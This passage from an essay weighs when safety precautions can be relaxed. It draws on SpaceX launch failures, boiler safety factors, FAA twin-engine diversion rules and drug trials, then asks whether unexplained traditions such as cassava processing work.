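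The Texas pad is a weaker example. Musk said afterwards that SpaceX had started building the steel plate three months before the launch, but that it was not ready in time. So the company already knew that the pad needed better protection, but it had wrongly concluded from an earlier engine test at about half thrust that the concrete would survive one launch. The flight mainly showed how badly the concrete would fail without the plate. SpaceX also did not bear all of the harm, since debris fell on land that other people owned or managed. The next Starship flew seven months later, after the Federal Aviation Administration had listed 63 corrective actions.

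Learning from test flights can also be slow and expensive. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) notes that Starship has had a string of three test failures and SpaceX put delays to the rocket at the top of its list of business risks.

### When deleting and restoring works

Deleting things and putting back the ones that matter is a way of learning from mistakes, and it works only if the mistakes show up quickly and people can survive them. Meeting Musk's quota doesn't show that this condition holds, because the quota counts only the deletions that somebody has noticed were wrong. A team could restore ten of 100 deleted parts, meet the quota, and still lack an eleventh that it needs on one flight in a thousand.

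SpaceX's long record of success does not rule out rare hazards. The 620 orbital launches that Tunguz counts are enough to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10 flights, but a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 flights would have about a 94% chance of not occurring in any of them.

Whether people can survive a mistake depends on what is at stake when it happens. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights, and Musk has said that the company could not have afforded a fourth failure. If the fourth flight had failed too, far fewer people would be recommending his methods, so the companies that survive to give advice are a biased sample. The CRS-7 failure destroyed cargo, but the same fault on a flight with astronauts could have killed them. NASA found that the Dragon cargo capsule survived the break-up and kept transmitting until it fell below the horizon. It had no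 software to open its parachutes in such an emergency, which SpaceX added for later flights.

An advocate of rebuilding from fundamentals can take account of all this without giving up the method. The person whose name is on a requirement could also be required to say how soon anyone would notice if it were gone, and who would be hurt. If the answer is that a car might sound louder, the team can delete the part and listen. If the harm would be rare or late, the team needs a test that deliberately causes the failure. SpaceX did this with the struts after CRS-7. Musk told reporters that the company had pulled on thousands of them and that a few broke far below their rating. The same test before the first launch would have exposed the weak struts without the loss of a rocket.

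## The case for changing precautions only on measured evidence

Defenders of unexplained precautions and people who reason from first principles disagree about who has to give a reason. On a third view, people should relax a precaution a little, measure what happens, and go further only if the results are good. Its supporters think a reason from either side is not enough, because an old rule may have survived by luck and a convincing argument for dropping it may leave something out.

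This position is mostly a working habit of standards committees, regulators and medical researchers, who rely on failure counts, tests to destruction and controlled trials. It has no famous advocate comparable to Burke or Musk.

### Thinner boilers

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the boiler tore through the four-storey building, the roof and floors collapsed, and fire reached survivors trapped under timber and machinery. Dozens of people died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), recounts that a five-person board then drafted a short set of boiler rules, including limits on pressure, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed them. ASME published the first edition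 of its own Boiler Code in 1914 and says volunteer experts still write and revise it.

The code's factor of safety determines how thick a boiler's wall must be. Pressure inside a cylinder stretches the wall, and the stress in the metal is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The code limits this stress to a fraction of the steel's tensile strength, which is the stress at which it breaks. With a factor of 5, the limit is a fifth of that strength. This gives a simple formula:

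thickness = factor of safety × pressure × radius ÷ tensile strength

For a steam vessel with a radius of 25 inches and a pressure of 220 pounds per square inch (psi), made of a common steel with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi, the formula gives a tenth of an inch of wall thickness for each unit of the safety factor.

| Factor of safety | Highest permitted stress | Wall thickness | Pressure that would burst the vessel |
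|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,000 psi | 0.50 in (12.7 mm) | 1,100 psi |
| 4 | 13,750 psi | 0.40 in (10.2 mm) | 880 psi |
| 3.5 | 15,714 psi | 0.35 in (8.9 mm) | 770 psi |

The cut from 5 to 4 removes 20% of the wall, and the cut from 4 to 3.5 removes another 12.5%. (The code's full formula gives walls about 1% thicker, and builders add metal for corrosion and weak seams.)

Engineers disagree about how the factor came down from 5 to 4. In DK44's forum thread *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, some participants trace the change to a wartime ruling that let builders use 4 to save steel if they met extra requirements. The ruling drew on good experience in the 1930s with boilers that were allowed the lower factor if they were inspected every year. Another participant objects that the 1943 code still used a factor of 5 for several materials, and credits a separate code that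 ASME and the oil industry published in 1934. In *1949 Code Allowables*, jharris3 lists the permitted stress for one steel as 13,750 psi in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952, which fits the wartime explanation better.

On either account, builders had years of experience with thinner walls before 4 became the general rule in the early 1950s. But a steel shortage is not evidence that thinner walls are safe. If the wartime story is right, the shortage led to a useful but unplanned experiment.

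The cut from 4 to 3.5 was more deliberate. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) set out the technical case, reviewing burst tests, failure records, welding, inspection and foreign codes. ASME first allowed the lower factor through two code cases, special rulings that supplement the code, and changed the code itself on 1 July 1999. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes the change to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of how metal cracks. Part of a large factor of safety covers things the designer doesn't know, such as whether a weld has a hidden flaw, so the wall needs less spare metal if inspectors can find the flaw.

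ASME loosened only some of its limits at first. According to the Hendrix Group, ASME kept a separate limit of 1.5 against the stress at which steel stretches permanently, and did not change the limits for metal that slowly deforms at high temperatures. In *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) compare later editions and find that different parts still have different factors. Vessels built under the code's more demanding alternative rules have a factor of 3 or 2.4, but many bolts still have 4 or 5.

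The new factor also does not automatically apply to old equipment. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board does not let owners recalculate an existing vessel with a higher permitted stress than the code allowed when it was built. This makes sense, because revising the code does not improve the steel or welds in a vessel from 1960.

Safety research was not the only reason for the change. Participants in the thread that DK44 started say that ASME wanted to catch up with European codes, which allowed thinner and therefore cheaper vessels, though one adds that the European codes required more inspection. A committee under commercial pressure may accept weak evidence too readily. Outsiders can at least check burst tests and failure records, unlike an appeal to competitiveness.

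### Two engines over the ocean

American airliners have had to stay near airports since at least 1936, when an airline had to show that there were landing fields every 100 miles along its route. A later version of the rule required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine, so that if one engine failed, the aircraft could land before the other failed too. According to Smithsonian Magazine, airlines crossing the Atlantic had to take detours to stay near Iceland or Greenland.

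The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. The rule dated from the era of piston engines, and jet engines were far more reliable. Someone reasoning from first principles could have declared the limit obsolete and calculated a better one, but the FAA wanted to see how particular engines performed in service before relaxing it.

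It had allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go 75 minutes from an airport since 1977. Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age* reports that the airline TWA also started its Boston–Paris service in February 1985 on a 75-minute basis. Then, in June 1985, FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set out how an airline could get approval for 120 minutes. The main conditions were:

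- Aircraft with the same type of engine had normally run it for 250,000 hours worldwide, so that the FAA could assess its record.
- The airline had a year's experience with that combination of aircraft and engine.
- The aircraft had at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire protection could last through the longest diversion with 15 minutes to spare.
- The crew showed on a test flight, or in a simulation, that they could cope with losing an engine.

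Most of the 250,000 hours could come from ordinary flights within the 60-minute limit, so airlines could collect much of the evidence for relaxing the precaution while still following it.

The 1985 circular set no maximum rate of engine shutdowns. FAA's 2003 rule proposal, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*, describes how officials at first used a "fix all problems" approach, requiring a remedy for each fault that appeared in service. The revised circular of 1988 added a numerical standard and raised the limit to 180 minutes. To qualify for 180 minutes, an engine type could have no more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A type with a rate of about 0.05 could qualify for 120 minutes, then move up to 180 after a year if fixes brought the rate down.

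The rate of single shutdowns matters so much because it can be used to estimate the chance of losing both engines, which was too rare to measure directly in the 1980s. As a rough calculation, two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours on an eight-hour flight. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of them stops is about 1 in 3,100, and the chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product of the two, or roughly 1 in 52 million flights. At that shutdown rate, 250,000 engine-hours would contain about five single shutdowns, enough for a first estimate of the rate.

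Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the risk of losing both engines to a quarter. The FAA proposal's risk index multiplies the route length by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. If the rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01, an aircraft on a route of the same length can fly four times as far from an airport on average without raising the index.

The FAA continued to extend the limit in steps. In 2000 it allowed 207-minute diversions, but only over the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a flight under the normal 180-minute limit. Its final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), allowed still longer diversions in certain regions. According to SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*, approval beyond 180 minutes requires an engine shutdown rate below 0.01 per 1,000 hours across the world fleet.

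The FAA counted fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the agency had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. The agency credits much of the improvement to the programme, since manufacturers had to fix recurring faults to keep their approvals. Relaxing the limit on these terms gave manufacturers a reason to make their engines reliable enough for the change to be safe.

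The FAA looks at the causes of engine shutdowns and does not withdraw an airline's approval because of a high shutdown rate alone, since a single shutdown can put a small airline over the limit. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would give it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below that limit.

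Regulators disagreed about whether tests could replace service experience. Boeing wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval from the day of delivery. The FAA agreed after requiring extra ground and flight tests and proof that the design avoided the faults of earlier aircraft. But according to Smithsonian Magazine, European regulators limited their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year.

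The same approach can lead to new precautions. When the FAA proposed extending some of the rules to aircraft with three or four engines, operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed the change was unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were now using more remote routes and that some diversion airports had closed. It also cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight. In the study, if the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after take-off, the aircraft would have to descend to thicker air, where it would burn too much fuel to reach either its origin or its destination. Despite the good record, the FAA required enough fuel to reach an airport.

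### Medicine's failed habits and failed theories

Medicine has a rare count of how often established practices fail when tested. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

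The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. But many of the treatments that failed testing had been used for years by trained people who wanted them to work and saw their patients regularly. If a bad practice can last under those conditions, the survival of a safety rule against a rare accident is weak evidence that the rule works.

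Reasoning from mechanism can fail just as badly. After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasonably concluded that the drugs would save lives, and many prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving patients one of the drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

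Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early.

An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, all already seriously ill, the doctor would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Any patient who survived with a steadier heartbeat would have looked like a success.

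The drugs were themselves a precaution, so CAST also shows that adding a safeguard can be the dangerous choice. It gives reason not to rely on either long use or clever argument. Doctors had growing experience with the drugs and a plausible theory behind them, but only a comparison with similar patients who did not take the drugs revealed the harm.

### When the disaster is too rare to count

CAST worked because heart attacks are common and the extra deaths came quickly. A company that wants to know whether it can drop a precaution against a once-in-10,000-runs disaster cannot do that kind of trial, because it would need far more runs without an accident than most companies will ever have. This is the position's most serious weakness. Companies that applied it strictly could not change any precaution against a very rare disaster, however useless, while a looser standard would let them treat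 a short run without accidents as proof, which is how SpaceX came to trust its struts.

Supporters reply that they can measure things that happen more often than the disaster. They can count near misses, as the FAA counted shutdowns of single engines, and test components until they break, as engineers did with pressure vessels. They can also increase exposure in stages, so that they are likely to discover a misjudged risk while fewer people depend on the change.

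Counting near misses works only if people know how a disaster would come about. Multiplying the failure rates of two engines gives the chance of losing both only if the engines fail for unrelated reasons, and the FAA says the "biggest threat" is something that stops several at once. A cloud of volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged every engine of a Boeing 747. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all its engines because mechanics had installed the same small part incorrectly on them. Two twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel and had to glide to a landing. The rate of single-engine shutdowns would not have predicted any of these events, so the FAA needs other precautions, such as not letting one person service both engines at the same time.

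A measurement can also mislead. Before CAST, doctors in effect treated extra heartbeats as near misses and counted them, but the drugs that reduced the extra heartbeats increased deaths. Henrich's cassava-processing mother made the same kind of mistake when she judged the food by its bitterness. A proxy is trustworthy only if somebody has checked that it rises and falls with the harm, which is difficult when the harm is very rare.

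Like deleting parts and restoring them, staged exposure works only if problems appear in time and people can survive the first failure. A year at 120 minutes is reasonable for engines, whose faults show up as shutdowns within thousands of hours, but it would be far too short to reveal chronic poisoning.

These replies therefore only partly answer the objection. They work well for a disaster that requires several ordinary failures, each of which people can observe and count, but poorly for a disaster that could come from a single unfamiliar cause, or for a precaution whose purpose nobody knows, because nobody can tell which near misses to count.

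### Four conditions for relaxing a precaution

The later boiler cut and the twin-engine programme have four things in common:

1. **Known function.** The engineers knew what the precaution protected people from.
2. **Substitute safeguard.** Something else took over at least part of its job.
3. **Stepwise change.** They relaxed it by a limited amount and reviewed the evidence before going further.
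4. **Way back.** They could restore the old protection if the new arrangement turned out badly.

Knowing a precaution's function requires more here than passing Chesterton's test. A reformer who learned that the 60-minute rule guarded against double engine failure would have satisfied Chesterton, but the FAA also needed to know how likely a double failure was and how that likelihood changed with distance. It did not need to know why officials in 1936 had chosen 100 miles.

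People may later lose the substitute because they forget that the relaxed rule depends on it. A boiler with a safety factor of 3.5 relies on good steel and competent inspection. If a manufacturer cuts inspections to save money, the thinner wall becomes more dangerous even though the safety factor hasn't changed. The FAA guards against this by continuing to monitor engine shutdown rates after it grants approval.

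Relaxed precautions are easiest to restore for airliners. If an engine type becomes unreliable, the FAA can withdraw the approval, and airlines can return to the longer routes. A boiler's owner can't thicken its wall once it is in service, but can lower the pressure. The example vessel with a 0.40-inch wall has a safety factor of 4 at 220 psi, and lowering the pressure to 176 psi would restore a factor of 5. Lowering the pressure protects people only if somebody notices the problem before the boiler bursts.

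Two successes cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary. A precaution that does nothing needs no substitute. A company can also drop a form that seems pointless at a few sites, compare those sites with the rest, and bring the form back if the work suffers. The conditions matter more as the possible harm grows. Tesla could easily have put back the fibreglass mats it took off its battery packs, but if they had been protecting against fire, the company might not have found out until a car burned.

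## Do traditions that their users cannot explain work?

The argument for keeping unexplained precautions rests on the factual claim that failure weeds out practices that do not work, even when nobody understands them. Some of the evidence comes from places where people changed an old practice and then fell ill or lost their crops. Psychologists have also tested the claim in laboratories by having one stranger after another take over the same task. We start with cassava because chemists can measure how much poison each step of the old procedure removes.

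### What each step does to cassava

Bitter cassava roots contain linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide when it breaks down. The plant keeps linamarin inside its cells and the enzyme that breaks it down in the cell walls, so the two meet only when something crushes the root. McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, explain that every effective way of processing cassava ruptures the cells, so that the enzyme can break down the linamarin, and then removes the cyanide, which dissolves in water and evaporates easily.

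The Tukanoan procedure does both. Grating ruptures the cells. Washing separates the pulp into liquid, starch and fibre. The liquid carries off dissolved cyanide, which escapes when the women boil the liquid into a drink. They let the starch and fibre stand for two days, which gives the remaining linamarin more time to break down, and then bake them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide fell at each stage they measured. McKey and colleagues, citing her work, put the total reduction from Amazonian methods at 97% to 99%.

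*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports measurements from a related Brazilian process. The roots began with 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. Grinding reduced this to 149, pressing out the liquid to 68, and roasting to 5. Grinding lowered the cyanide content by only 7%, but the later steps depend on it. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, cooks who boil, bake or fry fresh roots usually leave at least half of the cyanide in them, probably because heat disables the enzyme. Even a cook who could measure cyanide perfectly would have wrongly dropped grinding if they judged each step by how much it lowered the cyanide content.

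The last few per cent matter too. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* gives a range of 100 to 500 milligrams per kilogram for many fresh bitter roots, and an international limit of 10 for cassava flour. If a root starts at 400 and loses 90% of its cyanide, it still has 40, four times the limit. If it loses 98%, it has 8. (This ignores drying, which concentrates whatever is left.)

Henrich concludes from the Tukanoan case that the procedure protects people from a harm they could hardly have traced to its cause, and that they keep following it because they trust what they inherited. Dufour's measurements support the first conclusion but have no bearing on the second.

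### Faith or taste

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that the procedure works but doubt that anybody follows it blindly. The early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide, which reduces the bitterness and the risk of immediate sickness, so a cook can see what they are for. Only the two-day wait seems to be taken on faith. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste. She replied that the wait improves fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture. She also said that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread, and that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort".

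This reply is good but incomplete. Mercier and Morin write as if the women boil the cassava and then let it rest, but in Henrich's description they boil only the liquid. Mercier and Morin also admit that the Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, so people may have copied the wait first and acquired the taste later. They suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait, to see whether outsiders share the Tukanoans' preference.

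If Mercier and Morin are right, the women do have a reason for every step, but their reason for waiting is flavour rather than safety. A cook who waits for flavour will stop waiting once she finds a quicker way to make bread sour. Her family is then no safer than that of Henrich's imagined mother, who thought the whole procedure was about bitterness. The taste explanation weakens the claim that people copy blindly, but the practice still protects its users in a way they do not know about.

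The procedure may also have begun for reasons that had little to do with poison. Fresh cassava roots spoil soon after harvest, while flour and bread keep. McKey and colleagues describe a hypothesis that Amazonians first grew mild varieties and grated and pressed them to make food that would last. Grating and pressing also removed cyanide, so farmers could later have grown more poisonous plants without noticing any harm. Nobody yet knows whether the mild or the bitter varieties came first. If the hypothesis is correct, a method of preserving food became a safety precaution when the crop changed, without anyone planning it.

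The Tukanoans have mild cassava and could avoid much of the danger by growing it. They mainly grow the poisonous kinds anyway (Wilson and Dufour, 2002, *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*), and higher yields may explain this (Wilson and Dufour, 2017, *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*). The women themselves choose varieties mostly by what they plan to cook. In parts of Africa, women told researchers that they prefer bitter cassava because pests leave it alone and thieves are less likely to take roots that need immediate processing. These are sensible reasons for growing a poisonous crop, as long as people keep processing it.

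Henrich also treats Africa as a test of his argument, because cassava arrived there without the Amazonian processing methods and chronic poisoning followed. But McKey and colleagues point out that many African methods now remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and that food on both continents still contains some. The body needs sulphur from protein to make cyanide less toxic, and Amazonians who live on cassava often eat a lot of fish, which supplies this sulphur. Their diet, as well as their processing, may therefore help to keep them healthy. McKey and colleagues found no South American studies that measured cyanide compounds in people's blood or urine. Such measurements would help to separate the effects of diet and processing.

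### When people took shortcuts

People who shortened a working method provide stronger evidence that the processing matters. Konzo is a sudden, permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects women and children. It occurs when people eat too much cyanide and too little protein.

A large epidemic of konzo struck Mozambique during the drought of 1981. Other crops died, so people depended more on bitter cassava, which drought makes more poisonous. Hungry families also dried it in the sun for less time. The coast was relatively free of konzo, probably because people there ate fish. In a later comparison, flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year, against a recommended limit of 10.

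A reader commenting on Mercier and Morin's essay posted a passage from the book *Factfulness* in which Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the epidemic, described an additional cause. The government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned, because everyone had always processed it. Mercier replied that people may well have known why raw cassava was dangerous, since it causes immediate sickness, and that Henrich's argument concerns the later processing steps.

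The outbreaks in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, bear more directly on those later steps. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared villages in the Bandundu region, where konzo was common, with villages in Bas-Zaire, where it was absent. Women in Bandundu had traditionally soaked their roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway connected them to the capital, and traders who came by lorry asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because softer ones broke up on the road. Women in a hurry to sell then cut the soaking further, sometimes to a single night. Of the 50 women interviewed, 58% said they took shortcuts to sell more cassava, 28% to save time, and 23% because traders asked for it.

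These women knew that badly soaked cassava could cause headaches, vomiting and dizziness within hours, and health workers had told them about the suspected link to paralysis. In individual interviews, most said their own families ate only roots soaked for three nights, but in group discussions they said that in the dry season most families often ate the roots meant for sale. They were poor and needed the money, so they accepted a risk they partly understood.

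The two regions also differed in how women decided that the roots were ready. In Bandundu they looked for signs, mostly whether some roots floated or gave off bubbles, and none mentioned a minimum number of nights. In Bas-Zaire women looked for the same signs, but nearly all of them also had a minimum, which the groups agreed was four nights. A fixed minimum is harder to relax under pressure than a judgment about bubbles. But Bas-Zaire was also less poor, and its staple was a steamed cassava loaf, which requires soft, well-soaked roots. Cutting the soaking short would have ruined the loaf, so cooks there had a reason to soak the roots fully even if they never thought about cyanide.

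Banea and colleagues then had two village women prepare flour by three of the shortcuts, expecting to find less poison after longer soaking and drying. They found nothing so simple:

| Shortcut | Soaking | Drying | Cyanide in the flour (mg per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large root pieces | 24 hours | 60 hours | 115 |
| Small crumbs, one night | 24 hours | 5 hours | 26 |
| Small crumbs, two nights | 45 hours | 8 hours | 185 |

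The crumbs that had soaked for longer contained seven times as much cyanide as those soaked for one night. Their softer pulp had dried quickly, and the enzyme that breaks down linamarin stops working when the pulp gets too dry. The crumbs soaked for one night stayed damp, so their linamarin kept breaking down. A woman who concluded from this that one night was enough, and used larger pieces the next time, would have made flour with more than four times as much poison.

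Most of the poison in the large pieces was in a form that breaks down as the roots dry out in storage, which may be why nobody reported poisoning among customers in the capital. Families who ate the roots at home, soon after processing, consumed more of the poison. Traders who judged the shortened method by complaints from the city would have thought it safe.

### Maize and rice

Europeans adopted maize without the traditional way of preparing it, much as Africans did with cassava. Ancient Mexicans soaked maize in an alkaline solution, which makes its niacin, a B vitamin, available to the body. A diet of little but untreated maize causes pellagra, a potentially fatal disease of the skin, gut and brain. Slate Star Codex reports that Europeans and Americans ate untreated maize for four hundred years, during which, according to official statistics, three million Americans got pellagra and up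 to 100,000 died. The newcomers could see Mexicans soaking the grain, but nothing about the result suggested that soaking prevented a disease.

As with cassava, the harm depended on the rest of the diet. People who also ate enough meat or milk got niacin from other food and could eat untreated maize safely. A doctor who looked only at well-fed families would have found no reason for the traditional step, even though it was essential for the poor.

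Henrich adds an Australian case in his slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, which was named after his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded at Cooper's Creek in 1861, saw local people making bread from nardoo, a fern. Nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless people prepare it properly, and it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Aboriginal procedure involved grinding, leaching and heating the fern, and using a particular spoon made from a mussel shell. The explorers ate nardoo and died. But they were also short of other food, so their deaths are weaker evidence about the procedure than the konzo outbreaks are.

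Rice farmers in Bali share water that runs downhill from terrace to terrace, and water temples have traditionally coordinated when groups of farmers plant and leave their fields fallow. In the 1970s, as part of the Green Revolution, the government urged farmers to plant new, fast-growing rice as often as they could instead of following the temple schedule. Pests multiplied and water ran short. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer model of 172 farmers' associations along two rivers. If neighbours leave their fields fallow together, pests starve, but if too many farmers plant together, they all need water at once. In the model, harvests were best when farmers coordinated on roughly the same scale as the temples did.

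The model shows how the timetable could have worked, but farmers had changed their seeds and fertiliser as well as their planting dates, so it is hard to say how much damage the new dates caused. The farmers understood much of how the timetable worked. Lansing found that those upstream worried more about pests and those downstream more about water, which gave both groups a reason to coordinate. A practice that looks opaque to outsiders may make sense to the people who follow it. The planners saw only religion in the timetable, but they could have learned much of the reasoning behind it by asking the farmers.

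### Stories that fit too easily

Henrich's other examples have less evidence. He argues in the University of Notre Dame extracts that spices protect people from germs in food, citing two biologists who collected 4,578 traditional recipes and found more germ-killing spices in those from hotter countries. But hot countries differ from cold ones in many other ways. In 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues examined more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines and found little evidence that people use spices as an adaptation to the risk of infection.

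Henrich also suggests that Naskapi hunters in Labrador benefited from choosing their hunting grounds by the cracks in a heated caribou bone. Caribou can learn to avoid places where hunters keep returning, so a random choice might beat a hunter's own judgment. But Henrich says only that the cracks were "probably" random and that the ritual "may have" helped. To test the idea, someone would have to compare the catches of hunters who used the bone with those of hunters who did not.

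An ingenious person can find a hidden benefit in almost any custom. The cassava case is convincing because the explanation involves a substance that chemists can measure and because people fell ill when they shortened the process. Without similar evidence, a custom's supposed hidden benefit is only a hypothesis.

### Why bloodletting lasted

Bloodletting shows that failure does not reliably eliminate practices that don't work. Doctors in Europe drew blood to treat all kinds of illness for more than two thousand years, from ancient times until the 19th century, even though it weakened many of their patients.

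In a 2015 paper, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier considered three explanations for bloodletting: that it worked, that prestigious doctors sustained it, or that people find the idea appealing. They searched a large collection of anthropological reports and found the practice in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. Western medical prestige could not explain its presence in societies that had never heard of Western medicine, and a real medical benefit would not explain why people used it for such different illnesses.

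They then tested the third explanation on Americans, whose culture no longer practises bloodletting. The first participant in a chain read a story and retold it to the next, who passed it on in turn. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments, and the version that lasted best was also the most common version around the world. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting as people retold it.

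The experiments measured what people remember and retell, which is a less serious matter than choosing a treatment for a sick child. Still, they show that people pass on ideas that seem natural to them, whether or not those ideas work. The idea that something bad inside the body needs to come out apparently seems natural almost everywhere. Safety rules can spread in the same way, as the checklist cards on building sites may have done.

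Cassava processing, unlike bloodletting, has little intuitive appeal. It is long and tedious, and nothing about a two-day wait suggests that it would improve health. When a burdensome practice survives without such appeal, its survival needs another explanation. The practice might be beneficial, but people might also continue it because they like the taste of the bread or because anyone who stops is punished.

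### The wheel experiment

Field cases cannot easily show how a practice improved, because it improved long before anyone was there to record it. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi therefore recreated the process in an experiment with French university students, published in 2019. The students had to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible wheels.

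The wheel's speed depends on two things. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, just as skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. An off-centre wheel with more weight at the top and on the side facing downhill gets a better start. But moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheel balances the two effects.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Pay depended on a student's own results and those of the next person in the chain, so everyone had a reason to pass on good wheels.

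After the five tries, the students took a test of understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether both would be equally fast. Five pairs differed in how close the weights were to the hub, and the other five in how far off-centre the wheel was.

The wheels' average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, cutting the time to cover a metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved over two thirds of the possible improvement. Students in the fifth generation understood no more about what made a wheel fast than those in the first, with an average score of 4.47 out of 10 compared with 4.60.

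In a second set of 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of up to 340 characters for their successor. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both principles. Fifteen got one about keeping the weights close to the hub, 17 got one about making the wheel off-centre, and the other 18 got something irrelevant.

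The theories changed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what imbalance does. Those with the off-centre theory mostly built unbalanced wheels. Each group did better than students without a theory on test questions about its own principle and worse on questions about the other.

This is awkward for anyone who wants a written reason for every precaution. A true but incomplete reason can stop people from looking for others. Written reasons may still help, because a student who received the full theory could use both principles. But very few predecessors could write the full theory, even for a machine with only two principles to discover.

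### Did the students really learn nothing?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, read the paper while he and a colleague were writing an article arguing the opposite, that technology improves because people understand the physical world. He describes what they thought was wrong with the test in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, published by Springer Nature Communities. "No difference" was never the correct answer, but the students didn't know that. If they assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often, they would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time and lost those points.

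The scores make this objection plausible. Students' averages were about 4.5 points out of 10. Guessing at random among all three answers would give an expected score of 3.3, but ignoring "no difference" and guessing between the two wheels would give 5. A test on which students score lower than they would by guessing between the wheels may not be good at detecting a small gain in understanding.

Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. They also added a control group that took the tests without having used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reported that the wheels again improved over the generations, but this time understanding improved with them. In the team's follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture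 through convergent transformations*, students received incomplete or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels still improved and became more alike along the chain, which suggests that students worked out the missing parts for themselves.

The two teams agree that a chain of people can build a better wheel than its first member could, but disagree about whether the later members understand the wheel better. Osiurak's result does not prove that understanding caused the improvement, since people who inherit good wheels may learn from them. Even so, the result gives a reason to consult people with long experience of a practice, because they may be able to predict what a change will do even if they cannot explain the practice in words.

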